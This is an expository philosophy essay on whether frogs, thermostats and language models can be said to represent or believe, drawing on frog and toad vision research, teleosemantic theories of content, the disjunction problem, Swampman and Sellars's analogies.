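# Whether frogs, thermostats and language models represent and believe

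## What it means to say that something represents or believes

People use words for mental states to describe many things that are not people. Biologists write of what an animal sees or knows, engineers of what a machine detects or expects, and researchers in artificial intelligence of what a program believes. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about when such descriptions are literally true, and about what, if anything, would have to go on inside a thing to make them so. Here are three that people say in earnest:

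- The frog sees a fly.
- The thermostat thinks the room is too cold.
- The language model believes that Paris is the capital of France.

A language model is a program that produces text, trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next word. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the idea that these models have beliefs and concluded that "belief" is a useful description of highly capable models, even though the third sentence may sound like the loosest use of language of all.

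On the most natural reading, to say that a frog represents a fly is to say that something in the frog stands for the fly, which takes more than nerve activity that flies happen to set off. Similarly, a thermostat represents the temperature if some part of it stands for the temperature. A candle softening on a windowsill also changes with the heat, but it doesn't stand for the temperature. A language model believes that Paris is the capital of France if it takes this to be true, which requires more than reliably producing "Paris" after "the capital of France is".

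### Tracking and representing

A representation is a state inside an animal or machine that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. Maps and sentences also stand for things, though they are outside the head, and they are the easiest examples to start with. Dupre's *Correspondence and Construction* uses the map of the London Underground. A passenger at Shepherd's Bush who wants to reach Elephant & Castle cannot see from the platform how the stations connect. The lines on the map connect in the same pattern as the lines underground, so the passenger can use it to find out where to change, which is Oxford Circus. The map's accuracy explains why the passenger arrives, and a misprint would explain why the passenger got lost.

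A representation's content is what must be true for the representation to be accurate. Part of the content of a London Underground map is that two particular lines meet at Oxford Circus. An animal's inner state might have the content that there is food at a certain place. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, separates the question of what content a state has from the question of whether it is a representation at all. Someone can feel sure that something in the frog is a representation and still be unsure whether its content is about flies.

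Tracking is a much weaker relation. A state tracks a condition when it varies reliably with that condition, whether or not it represents anything. Smoke tracks fire, the number of rings in a stump tracks the age of the tree, and your heart rate tracks your excitement. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of green leaves, which track past sunlight. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, calls this natural information and points out that it is everywhere in the physical world and needs no cognitive system.

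A forester can use the rings to represent the tree's age, but as Martínez observes, nothing in the tree uses them that way. No part of the tree does anything because it has forty rings rather than fifty. On the view that Martínez describes, a representation has both a producer, which brings it about, and a consumer, which uses it, and the rings have no consumer until the forester counts them.

The rings also cannot be wrong. A tree that has lived through severe droughts might have fewer rings than years, but its rings are still exactly what those growing seasons produced. The person who counts forty rings and concludes that the tree is forty years old has made the mistake. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes information, which is always true, from a representation, which may not be.

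A state misrepresents when it is wrong about what it stands for. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, you glimpse crumpled paper blowing along the street and see it as a cat. Your inner state has the content *cat*, but its target is the paper. The state is present and active, and you might even call to the paper as you would to a cat. This differs from having no cat-state at all, as when you are looking the other way, and from having damage to the part of the brain that produces such states.

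Tracking alone cannot explain how a state can be mistaken. If a state's content were simply whatever causes it, then when crumpled paper caused your cat-state, the content would become *cat or crumpled paper*, and the state would be accurate. The same would be true of every other apparent mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises it against some ambitious claims in machine learning, where "representation" usually means any internal encoding of data that a network can work with. The paper does not object to that usage, but argues that if an internal state goes up when a network processes pictures of dogs, and also when it processes a badly lit horse, the correlation does not settle whether the state means *dog* and is sometimes mistaken, or means something broader and is always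 right.

Baker and colleagues give an example of the same problem. Someone puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image and reaches to the left for an object on the right. It seems obvious that the person's visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet the visual states carry as much information about location as before, since a consistent flip loses nothing. A scientist who recorded only the correlations between visual states and locations would find no error. The error shows up when the states send the hand to the wrong place.

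So it matters whether a system uses a state, and showing that it does takes a different kind of evidence. In one standard task, a subject watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many parts of the nervous system carry information about the motion. When experimenters interfere with area MT, a region of the visual brain, a monkey's judgments change. A scientist might be able to read the direction just as well from other regions where interference does not change the judgment. Those regions would track the motion, but on this evidence the monkey would not be using them to decide.

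To represent something, a state must affect behaviour *because* it varies with that thing. A driver stops for petrol because the needle on the fuel gauge varies with the level in the tank. The gauge's weight also slightly affects how the car moves, but that effect doesn't count, because it would be the same if the needle were stuck. In an animal, natural selection or learning may have kept a state in place because its variation guides behaviour in this way.

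Unlike smoke, the Underground map can help a passenger plan a journey at home, miles from any of the stations. A state is decoupled when it guides behaviour while the thing it stands for is not acting on the senses. People constantly think in this way, and Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, mentions the apple in his rucksack, a mountain in Tibet and the future explosion of the sun. A scrub jay also uses a decoupled state when it flies back to food it buried earlier, and if someone has tricked the bird about the location, that state is wrong as well.

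Decoupling is persuasive evidence of representation because so much successful behaviour is possible without decoupling. A fielder could catch a ball by working out where it will land. Or, in an example that Martínez reports, the fielder could run so that the ball appears to move at a constant velocity, which will bring the two together. The second method doesn't require anything to stand for the landing place. The fielder keeps watching the ball and adjusting, so the method works only while the ball is in view.

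### Perceiving and believing

The frog sentence is about seeing and the Paris sentence about believing. Seeing involves perceptual representation, whose content is roughly that *this is there now*, for example that a cab is approaching or that an edge is just ahead. Such a state normally comes and goes with the thing it is about, whereas beliefs last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, and then mentions it while watching a video about molluscs with his or her daughter. Kai still believed it during the days in between. A person likewise believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, as Chalmers (2025) remarks of himself in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*.

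Most philosophers classify belief as a propositional attitude, which is a stance, such as believing or wanting, that a subject has towards a proposition. The proposition is what is believed or wanted, and "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. The attitude and the proposition can vary independently. Chalmers illustrates why this matters in practice with two AI systems, one that believes an earthquake has occurred and one that has an earthquake as its goal. Both are related to much the same proposition, so finding the concept *earthquake* active inside a system would not show which attitude it had.

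Beliefs also guide behaviour in combination with other beliefs and desires. A person who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella only if they also believe that umbrellas keep the water off and want to stay dry. Someone who enjoys getting wet can have the same belief and leave the umbrella at home. So no single behaviour goes with the belief, and it can equally lead someone to bring in the washing, call off a match or conclude that the garden can wait. A perceptual state may combine with beliefs and desires in this way, and in people it constantly does, but it could also be wired to one response and nothing else and still be a perceptual representation.

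Many theorists add a condition that the philosopher Gareth Evans called the generality constraint. A system that can represent that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to represent that *a* is G and that *b* is F. The parts of sentences can be recombined in this way. So can the parts of maps, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief points out, since anyone who can draw the river north of the mountain can draw the mountain north of the river. A system can therefore meet the constraint without representing things in a language.

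An account of representation can explain much of what a frog or a program represents without settling whether it feels anything. A person walking down a busy street adjusts each step to the path and the oncoming crowd, mostly without noticing. Shea takes the processing behind those adjustments to involve representations, and sets consciousness aside as a separate and harder problem. He also sets belief aside and builds his theory for simpler states. But beliefs are similar in this respect, since a person consciously thinks about very few of them at any given moment. Some would object that only a conscious being can believe anything, but that claim needs an argument beyond the fact that the believers we know best are conscious.

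### Five questions for any case

One can put the same five questions to a frog, a thermostat and a language model.

1. Does the state track the thing? Correlations answer this, ideally from more than one setting. It is the easiest test to pass, and the candle on the windowsill passes it.
2. Does the system use the state because it tracks the thing? Here an experimenter has to change the state and watch what happens, or find out how the state came to have its job.
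3. Can the state be wrong? A yes needs some account of what the state is about that does not depend on an onlooker's convenience. Otherwise the "error" may be like the forester's, and belong to the onlooker.
4. Can the state work while the thing is absent? The test is to remove the thing and see whether behaviour still fits it.
5. For belief, does the state combine freely with other states across tasks? The telling cases are new tasks, for which the system did not acquire the state in the first place.

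Theorists disagree about which of these tests a representation, or a believer, has to pass. Martínez reports that they agree only about the extremes, where river pebbles do not represent and some activity in the visual brain probably does. Many cases in between are disputed, including the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Liberal theorists count many of these as representations, while stricter ones want proof that appealing to content explains something that a simpler causal account would leave out.

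Philosophers disagree even about the third question. Many regard the capacity for error as essential to representation. In a 2023 proposal for language technology, Harding made it one of three criteria, reasoning that representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the criterion, arguing that neither explains anything on its own, so a test for representations does not need it. That may be fair advice about testing, but without some possibility of error it is hard to say how a representation differs from a state that tracks something and happens to be useful.

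Dupre also offers an alternative to the fourth question, one that does not require the thing to be absent. He looks for behaviour that fits the surroundings in a way that sensory stimulation cannot explain. A small cup nearby and a large one further off can cast the same image on the eye, yet a person reaches to the right distance. Dupre concludes that some inner state represents the distance, even though the cup is in view throughout. Anyone who requires decoupling will find this test too lenient, but it would be odd to deny that people see how far away things are.

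The disagreement goes deeper for belief, because some philosophers think that inner states are irrelevant to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democrats. Nobody knows what is in his head, but it still seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. If his behaviour and his dispositions to behave make that true, the first four questions lose most of their importance for belief, and the fifth becomes a question about his pattern of behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, focus instead on the inner states of language models. They look for an internal state that is accurate, coherent, used by the model, and uniform across subjects, though they acknowledge that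 many accounts of belief don't require one.

Two people could agree on all five answers for the thermostat and still argue about whether it "really" represents. They may then be arguing about a word. Chalmers suspects that some disputes over belief are like this, and thinks that there are several related notions of belief: belief1, belief2 and so on. He also thinks that which systems have which of these can be a substantive question, and the five questions help to answer it.

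### Presupposing a human-style mind

Presupposing a human-style mind means building language, self-awareness or human concepts into the meaning of "represents" or "believes", so that anything without them is ruled out by definition. Such a requirement can also be argued for, as the philosopher Donald Davidson did when he claimed that a believer must have the concept of belief, and that this takes language. But many developmental psychologists have suggested that children under three do not grasp that beliefs can be false. If such children therefore lack the concept of belief, Davidson's view implies that two-year-olds believe nothing, which seems implausible. Chalmers considers the more general possibility that belief depends on details of human psychology, in which case a Martian who seemed to believe things might not. He doubts that the meaning of "belief" is that narrow.

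The five questions do not require sentences, a self, or a person's concept of a fly.

The word "believes" can also mislead listeners. Someone who hears that a model believes something about Paris may picture a mind that has thought about the city and would be embarrassed to be wrong. Researchers have tried to guard against this. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) ascribes beliefs to AI systems in a precise sense but declines to ascribe "mind" or "consciousness". Chalmers proposes a broader class, generalized propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind and can include a mouse's map-like representation of places. He is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal, although it may have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. This milder vocabulary avoids suggesting an inner life, but the third question remains,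 because if the thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees, something must count as its getting the temperature wrong.

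## The frog and the fly

A frog catches a fly by flicking out its tongue, and it will do the same to an air-gun pellet thrown past it. Whether the frog has made a mistake depends on what its inner state stands for. The frog was wrong about the pellet if the state stands for a fly, but right if it stands for any small, dark, moving thing, even though it got no food. Philosophers have argued about this case since the 1980s, helped by how much biologists know about frog and toad vision.

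### What the frog's optic nerve carries

*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports that frogs hunt by sight and seem not to notice anything that keeps still. A frog will starve to death surrounded by motionless food, but it will leap at anything that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one, including a bit of dangled meat.

Earlier researchers had studied the frog's eye mainly with small spots of light, but Lettvin and colleagues wanted to show frogs things they would eat or flee from. They opened a small flap of bone in the skull and recorded with a fine electrode, either from single fibres of the optic nerve or from the tectum, the part of the brain where those fibres end. The frog lay on a cork platform under a moist cloth, which makes frogs keep still. It faced the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere fourteen inches across.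 The experimenters attached small magnets to discs, squares and other objects, and moved the objects around the inner surface with a larger magnet on the outside.

They found four main groups of fibres. Each fibre responds to events in one patch of the visual field.

- Contrast detectors have patches about 2 degrees wide. They fire when a sharp edge moves into the patch, and keep firing if it stops there.
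- Convexity detectors have somewhat larger patches and fire at small dark objects with a curved or cornered outline.
- Moving-edge detectors, with patches of about 12 degrees, fire at any visible edge, but only while it moves.
- Dimming detectors have the largest patches, about 15 degrees, and fire when the light falls.

The convexity detectors became famous. A fibre did not fire when the experimenters moved a dark square through its patch with a straight side in front, but it fired well when a corner went first. It responded more to jerky movement than to smooth movement, and hardly at all to objects lighter than the background. In the best-known test, the experimenters waved a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's-eye view, in front of the frog, and the fibre did not fire. It fired strongly when they used a magnet to move a fly-sized object across the picture,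 but not when they fixed the object to the picture and moved the two together. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

This is very selective tracking, but the frogs in the experiment were lying still and catching nothing, so the recordings could not show that these fibres trigger the tongue. The nickname also overstated how specific the fibres are, since the physiologist Otto-Joachim Grüsser later found that no type of retinal fibre in frogs or toads is specific to prey.

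### Ewert's toads

Jörg-Peter Ewert, a neurobiologist at the University of Kassel, looked for prey recognition further into the brain. His group moved black cardboard shapes past a toad at a constant speed and counted how often it tried to catch them. When a strip moved lengthwise, like a crawling worm, the toad was more likely to treat it as prey the longer it was, within limits. When the strip moved broadside, extra length had the opposite effect. A toad might hunt a strip moving one way and ignore the same strip moving the other, so it could not have been responding to shape alone or movement alone.

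The group also recorded from single neurones in toads that were free to move. One type in the tectum, called T5.2, fired a strong burst when a strip of 2.5 by 20 millimetres moved lengthwise, just before the toad turned towards it. When the strip moved broadside, the neurone hardly fired and the toad did not try to catch it. The experimenters then destroyed part of the pretectum, a neighbouring region that normally inhibits the tectum. Afterwards, the same neurone also fired strongly at the broadside strip, and the toad turned to catch it.

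This is better evidence of use than the 1959 recordings, because the experimenters changed the neurone's response and the behaviour changed with it. The evidence is imperfect because the damage also left toads unable to judge distance, and they tried to catch things that only seemed to move because the toads themselves were moving. Ewert thinks several types of neurone jointly select the response. Philosophers simplify when they use "the frog's state" to mean whatever in the visual brain sets off the strike.

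### Selected function

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. The pumping helped animals survive and breed, and the noise did not, so only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected function, the effect for which natural selection kept it. Learning can also give a state a selected function, and training may do the same for a state in an artificial network.

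Something can have a function it cannot perform. One function of the pineal gland is to secrete melatonin. A damaged gland that secretes none still has that function, which is why a doctor can call it defective. Functions can also be lost. The forelimbs of penguins' ancestors were for flying, but penguins' flippers are not, so some theorists hold that only recent selection determines function.

Teleological theories of content, or teleosemantics, use selected functions to explain how a state can be wrong. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state misrepresents when it has that function but fails to perform it.

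Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, sets out a basic version of teleosemantics with two conditions. First, states of this type must exist today partly because they helped the animal's ancestors when the content was true. Second, the content must be specific to the state. A fly's being on the left meets this second condition because it matters only to the state that sends the frog's tongue left. Oxygen does not, because the frog needs it to catch a fly on either side, so it is not part of what any of these states represents.

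This basic theory excludes pellets as the content, because no frog's ancestors did well by eating them. But it allows at least three other contents, since ancestral frogs did well when they struck at a small dark moving thing, at a fly, and at food. The philosopher Karen Neander pointed out that the frog detects small dark moving things in order to catch flies, and catches flies in order to eat.

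### Three answers

Neander argues that the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving. A visual system can only have been selected for responding to a feature if ancestral systems responded to it. A frog's eye is sensitive to size, darkness and movement but not to nourishment, so a nutritious fly and a worthless one that looked the same would have the same effect on it. Neander also thinks that vision scientists need this kind of content, because their explanations of how an animal sees start with visible features.

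She adds that it would be strange to say that a healthy frog is mistaken whenever it strikes at an inedible speck, since its visual system is working as it should. People often make mistakes without malfunctioning, but they do so through inference and learning, whereas she takes the frog to be hard-wired. That view may be too simple, since Ewert reports that toads regularly fed mealworms from an experimenter's hand start to treat the hand itself as prey.

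Neander's argument may also imply that the frog represents its own retina, since the frog's visual system responds to the pattern of light there too. Nobody wants to say this, and Neander replies that selection kept the response to the light only as a means of responding to the object. Several critics doubt this reply. Evidence from toads gives her some support, because in a toad that is free to move, tectal neurones respond to an object's real size rather than the size of its image, a form of perceptual constancy.

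Ruth Millikan argues that the frog's state represents frog food. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she starts with the part of the animal that uses the state, here the system that moves the tongue. Its function is to provide the frog with food. She then asks what had to be true for the state to lead ancestral frogs to a meal, which is that there was food where the tongue went. The state can have this content even if it is often wrong, since food only had to be there often enough for frogs to benefit.

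One objection is that feeding successfully depends on much more than the presence of food. An infected fly might kill the frog, and so might a crow standing nearby. It seems to follow that the state has the content *uninfected food with no crow about*, which is absurd. Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of producing a state with that content only if it received signals carrying information about infection and crows, which it doesn't. Critics dispute whether this reply works and whether it fits the rest of her theory.

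Paul Pietroski's objection to Millikan's theory uses an invented animal, the kimu. Because of a mutation, red things put kimu in a brain state they enjoy, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the rising sun. This keeps them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state roughly means that there are fewer snorf this way. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would run into a crowd of them to get to a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. It seems a serious drawback, and Neander's theory avoids it because on that theory the state represents red.

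The everyday answer is that the frog sees a fly. David Papineau comes close to it by asking what the prey-catching system does without the help of the stomach and other organs. He says it catches flying insects, so the frog's state represents a flying insect. Bergman objects that one could equally say it represents a *non-poisonous flying insect*, since the frog has no separate system for making sure that its prey isn't poisonous.

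### Fodor's objection

Jerry Fodor, who raised the disjunction problem, argued that natural selection cannot determine whether the frog represents flies or small dark moving things. Suppose that where frogs evolved, every fly was a small dark moving thing and every such thing was a fly. A frog that snapped at flies would have eaten the same meals as a frog that snapped at small dark moving things, so selection could not have favoured one over the other. A biologist can describe the frog's function either way, and if the content of the frog's representation depends on which description the biologist picks, that content isn't a fact about the frog.

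Fodor sometimes made the point with pellets. The ponds where frogs evolved contained no pellets, so *fly* and *fly or pellet* also picked out the same things there. If the content of the frog's state is *fly or pellet*, a frog that strikes at a pellet represents it correctly.

The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts thump whenever they pump, but selection kept them for pumping, because thumping did nothing to help. This deals with the pellet reasonably well, since no ancestral frog benefited from something because it was "a fly or a pellet". Artiga points out in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that one could just as well ask about "a mosquito or a flying pig". He thinks that ruling out such gerrymandered properties is a general problem for philosophy, and that it is unfair to hold it against theories of content in particular.

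The reply doesn't help to choose between Neander and Millikan, though, because both kinds of property had effects. A fly's being small, dark and moving caused the frog to strike, and its being food kept the frog alive. Neander gives the example of a gene that changes an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope takes up more oxygen, so it can move to higher ground, where it finds better pasture and stays healthier. Selection kept the gene because of that whole series of effects. The frog's case has the same structure, and would even if some small dark moving things in the pond had not been flies.

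### One hundred firings

Suppose that the frog's state fires a hundred times. Flies cause 95 of the firings and pellets cause 5.

On a pure tracking theory, where the content is whatever causes the state, the content is *fly or pellet* and there are no errors. Counting only the most common cause makes the content *fly* and gives a plausible five errors, but the content then depends on where the frog is. If the frog moves to a laboratory where pellets cause 95 of the firings and flies cause 5, the content becomes *pellet*, and the frog is wrong every time it catches a fly. Theories based on selected function avoid this because the content depends on what happened to the frog's ancestors, which doesn't change when the frog is moved.

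The table shows the number of errors on each theory, in this case and in two variations. In one variation, two of the 95 flies are poisonous. In the other, all the flies are good to eat, but there is one more firing, when a frog with brain damage strikes at an experimenter's hand. Real frogs with damage to the thalamus do this, and even strike at their own limbs.

| Content | 95 flies, 5 pellets | Two flies are poisonous | One extra firing, at a hand |
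|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever causes the state (pure tracking) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small, dark, moving thing (Neander) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flying insect (Papineau) | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Frog food (Millikan) | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Neander's theory and pure tracking have the same implication for the pellets and differ only on the damaged frog. Under pure tracking, the content of that frog's state expands to include hands, whereas under Neander's theory a hand is too big to fit the content, so the state misrepresents it.

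Manolo Martínez noticed that choosing between Neander's content and Millikan's means choosing whether to maximise the share of firings that are true or the share of true firings that offer a meal. If the content is *small, dark, moving thing*, as Neander holds, all of the original hundred firings are true, but only 95% of them offer a meal. If it is *frog food*, as Millikan holds, only 95% of the firings are true, but all of the true ones offer a meal. It would be nice to maximise both shares, and nothing in the frog's history makes one more important than the other.

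According to Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, any theory that grounds content in an animal's evolutionary or learning history faces a persistent tension here between giving states definite contents and leaving enough room for them to be wrong. As the title suggests, Buckner proposes a forward-looking theory instead.

### Does it matter if there is no single answer?

Artiga thinks there is a single answer, which we can find by asking how the candidates are related. People with cystic fibrosis often have inflamed lungs and are often infertile. The disease helps explain both symptoms, but neither symptom explains the disease. Artiga proposes that, similarly, a state represents whichever candidate property best explains why the others tend to occur together. His own example is a dragonfly that is assumed, for simplicity, to eat only mosquitoes.

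If the frog ate only flies, the answer would be *fly*, and five of the original hundred firings would be errors. Being a fly explains why something is small, dark, moving and nutritious, whereas being small doesn't explain why it is nutritious. But real frogs eat many kinds of small animal, so it's less clear which property explains the others. It might be *insect*, or just *small animal*. Neander could also repeat her complaint, because a frog's eye is no more sensitive to being a fly than to being nutritious.

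Bergman thinks that there may be no single answer and that this is fine. Specialists disagree about which content a good theory *ought* to give the frog, even before they compare theories. He argues that the best explanation for this disagreement is that the content really is indeterminate. The word "bald" is indeterminate too, since there is no exact number of hairs below which a man is bald, but people still use it to say true and false things.

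Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, concludes that vagueness is most likely a different phenomenon, but defends the main idea on other grounds. He proposes two tests for any theory of content: whether it accounts for the contents that people actually ascribe, and whether it lets content do its job, which includes setting a standard that a state can fail to meet. He argues that an indeterminate theory can pass because having several candidate contents is very different from having no limits on content.

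Of the hundred firings, the 95 caused by good flies are right on all three candidates. The extra firing at the hand is wrong on all three. Only the five firings at pellets are unsettled, because they are right on one candidate and wrong on the other two. So the frog can be definitely wrong about the hand even if there is no fact about whether it was wrong about the pellets.

Artiga worries that the indeterminacy would spread to the many states in the human brain, below the level of belief, that are in the same position as the frog's. Cognitive scientists seem to treat these states as having definite contents. Bergman's answer covers beliefs, because he thinks their role in inference fixes their contents more precisely. A person who believes there is a fly in the room will draw different conclusions than someone who believes there is food in it. Nothing a frog does seems to depend on whether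 its state means *fly* or *food*, so in the frog's case the indeterminacy does look harmless.

### A frog with no history

All these theories make content depend on the past, which leads to a well-known objection. Donald Davidson imagined that particles collide by chance and form an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, has no ancestors and has never learned anything. He would talk about philosophy and greet Davidson's friends, and they would notice nothing odd. But no part of him has a selected function, so according to teleosemantics he has no beliefs, desires or perceptions. Many people find that impossible to accept.

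The same accident could produce a frog that sits by the pond and strikes at 95 flies and 5 pellets, as the ordinary frog did. According to the theories in the table that rely on selected function, this frog would make no errors, but only because its states would have no content that could be wrong.

Some defenders argue that intuitions about such cases are unreliable. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a copy of his old car. In the copy, the needle on what looks like the fuel gauge doesn't move with the fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it isn't failing to do anything, even though we are inclined to call it broken. Our inclination to credit Swampman with beliefs may be a similar mistake.

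Others, including Millikan and Neander, say that such intuitions are irrelevant. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical make-up would not be water, even if everyone called it that. Whether a state has content might likewise depend on a hidden historical fact. If so, the way to test a theory of content is to see whether it assigns the right contents to the states of real animals.

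The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder problem for anyone who thinks that a physical copy of a conscious person would be conscious. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, so his sensation already seems to have content. Dretske responds by denying that Swampman is conscious.

Shea's theory weakens the objection. On his view, a process can also acquire a function by having helped the individual itself survive. After a swamp frog had fed itself for a few weeks, its processes would begin to have functions, although its first strike would still not represent anything.

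How much the objection matters depends on what content is supposed to explain. The swamp frog catches flies because its inner state varies with the flies' positions, just as an ordinary frog's does, and we can explain this without appealing to history. But saying that either frog was *wrong* about something requires a standard, and selection is one of the few things that could supply one without relying on an observer's opinion.

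### The five questions put to the frog

The frog's convexity detectors track small dark moving objects in bright and dim light, and even against a moving picture of grass. In a pond where most such objects are flies, they also track flies.

The evidence that an animal uses the state because it tracks the thing is best for toads, where damage to the pretectum changed the response of a tectal neurone and the toad's hunting together. For frogs, the argument rests more on selection, since a frog whose strikes didn't depend on where its prey was would soon starve.

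On every theory based on selected function, the frog's state can be wrong. These theories agree that it is wrong when a damaged frog strikes at a hand, but they differ on whether it is wrong when a frog strikes at a pellet.

There is little sign that the frog's internal state can work while the thing it responds to is absent. Lettvin and colleagues report that a frog remembers a moving thing only while it stays in view and nothing distracts the frog. A convexity detector can go on firing at an object that has stopped moving, but a tenth of a second of darkness ends the response for good. Some contrast detectors stay weakly active for a minute or more after the lights go out if an edge was in view beforehand. Nobody showed that this activity guides anything the frog does, so it doesn't count as decoupling.

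A belief combines freely with other states across tasks. A person who sees a fly, for example, can swat it, open a window or put a lid on the jam. The frog's state combines with others only slightly. In toads, the T5.2 neurones respond very weakly when the animal is full or in its mating season, and hand-feeding can widen what counts as prey. But the state still leads to turning, approaching and snapping, and there is no evidence that a frog can use it for anything the frog has not done before.

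## The analogy from human minds to other systems

Children learn the word "sees" from people, who can say what they see, and biologists then apply it to frogs, which can't. The traditional justification for this is an argument by analogy, best known as a reason for thinking that other people have minds. The philosopher Carrie Figdor gives a popular version in *2. The Evidence*, a post about her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018). A woman takes her own mental states to cause her behaviour, and she observes that other people behave similarly. Either mental states cause their behaviour too, or she is unique and something else causes theirs. The idea that everyone has mental states explains both her behaviour and theirs, so it is probably true.

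David Hume argued by analogy with humans that animals think, citing the way animals behave. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, by thought he meant belief, which he defined as a lively idea or image that comes from earlier sensory experience. Povinelli and colleagues, quoted in *Povinelli et al. on "Reinterpretation"*, point out that such arguments assume people can tell, by introspection or something like it, which of their mental states produce which behaviours. If people are often wrong about why they do things, the argument already has a problem in the human case.

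### Comparing things and comparing relations

Hume's analogy is first-order, meaning that it compares the things themselves. Applying it to the frog would imply that the frog's inner state resembles a human percept, perhaps by being an image of a fly. It's hard to know what would count as evidence for that, since frogs can't describe what they see.

A second-order analogy compares relations, so the frog's state need not resemble a percept. It only has to be related to the fly and the strike as a percept is related to its object and the resulting act. "Second-order analogy" is not an established term, but the idea is familiar. *LLMorphism* (2026) draws on the psychologist Dedre Gentner, who thinks that analogy involves mapping relations from one domain onto another. When physicists compared the atom to the solar system, they meant that electrons are related to the nucleus roughly as planets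 are to the sun, not that the nucleus is hot like the sun.

For the frog, the mapping looks like this:

| | A person reaching for a cup | A frog striking at a fly |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The cup | The fly |
| Inner state | The person's percept | Activity in the frog's visual brain |
| How the state depends on the object | The percept changes when the cup moves | The activity changes when the fly moves |
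| How the act depends on the state | The percept steers the hand | The activity steers the tongue |
| Success | The person gets the cup | The frog gets a meal |
| Failure | The hand meets a painting of a cup | The tongue meets a pellet |

The last row of the table pairs failed acts, but a failed act does not always involve a mistaken state. The person mistook the painting for a cup, whereas on Neander's theory the frog's state was accurate about the pellet and the frog was merely unlucky. The table also leaves out much about the person, such as how the cup looks to them and their knowledge of what cups are for.

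The argument then runs as follows.

1. When a person sees a cup, the cup causes a state in the person, and the state guides what the person does with the cup.
2. Relations like these make the state a representation of the cup, whatever it consists of and however it feels.
3. A fly causes a state in the frog, and the state guides the strike.
4. So the frog's state is related to the fly and the strike as the person's state is related to the cup and the reach.
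5. So the frog's state is a representation too.

Step 4 is the second-order analogy, and experiments can support it. Step 2 is more doubtful. Someone who thinks a percept is about a cup only because the person consciously experiences the cup will reject it. Someone who accepts it still has to say which relations are "like these", because if the list is too short, the argument will count too many systems as representing.

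The argument also does not show that the frog believes anything. A person's beliefs are related to objects and acts, and also to the person's other beliefs and desires. The frog's state has few relations of this second kind.

### Sellars on speech, thought and maps

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) used analogy to explain how people acquired the concept of a thought, and again to explain what animals have.

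In a 1956 essay, Wilfrid Sellars imagined ancestors of ours who could talk about objects, behaviour and speech but had no words for inner states. A genius called Jones then proposes the theory that people act intelligently even when silent because episodes resembling speech go on inside them. O'Shea explains in *Historical Reflections on Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) on Thought and Representation* that public speech is the model for thought in this story. The role that a sentence plays is what carries over from speech to thought, so Jones needn't suppose that there are tiny sounds in the head.

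Akagi (2009), in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*, explains what such a role is. To say that "rot" in German means *red* is to say that "rot" does in German what "red" does in English. People say these words in response to certain things they see, draw conclusions from what they have said, and act on those conclusions. Someone might look at a tomato and say "That's red", infer that it is ripe, announce "I'll pick it", and pick it. A thought that the tomato is red plays the same role silently. The role doesn't specify what material must play it, just as the rules of chess don't specify whether the pieces are wood or ivory. Sellars remarked in 1956 that many people would already think it reasonable to identify thoughts with events in the brain.

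Sellars had a separate analogy for sensations. *Sellars and Knowing the Thing-In-Itself* (Reider 2012) quotes Willem deVries, who describes it as likening sensations to inner replicas. A sensation's properties correspond to those of the object, and the arrangement of sensations corresponds to the arrangement of objects in space. This seems closer to the frog's case than inner speech does.

Jones's theory also avoids the problem about introspection. Descartes thought that people know their own thoughts directly and infallibly, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* explains. For Sellars, a thought is something a theory introduces to explain behaviour. Science can revise that theory, so our account of human thought is open to correction as well.

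In *Mental events* (1981), Sellars turned to animals, calling a state representational if it comes from a system of dispositions that the organism uses to construct maps of its surroundings. He wrote that natural selection can produce such a system, and gave bees as an example. Akagi describes a distinction between the order in which people come to understand things and the order in which those things came to exist, which explains why Sellars still began with language. People have to know about tables before they can learn about molecules, although molecules had to exist first. Similarly, people understand speech first and use it to understand simpler representations, although speech appeared last.

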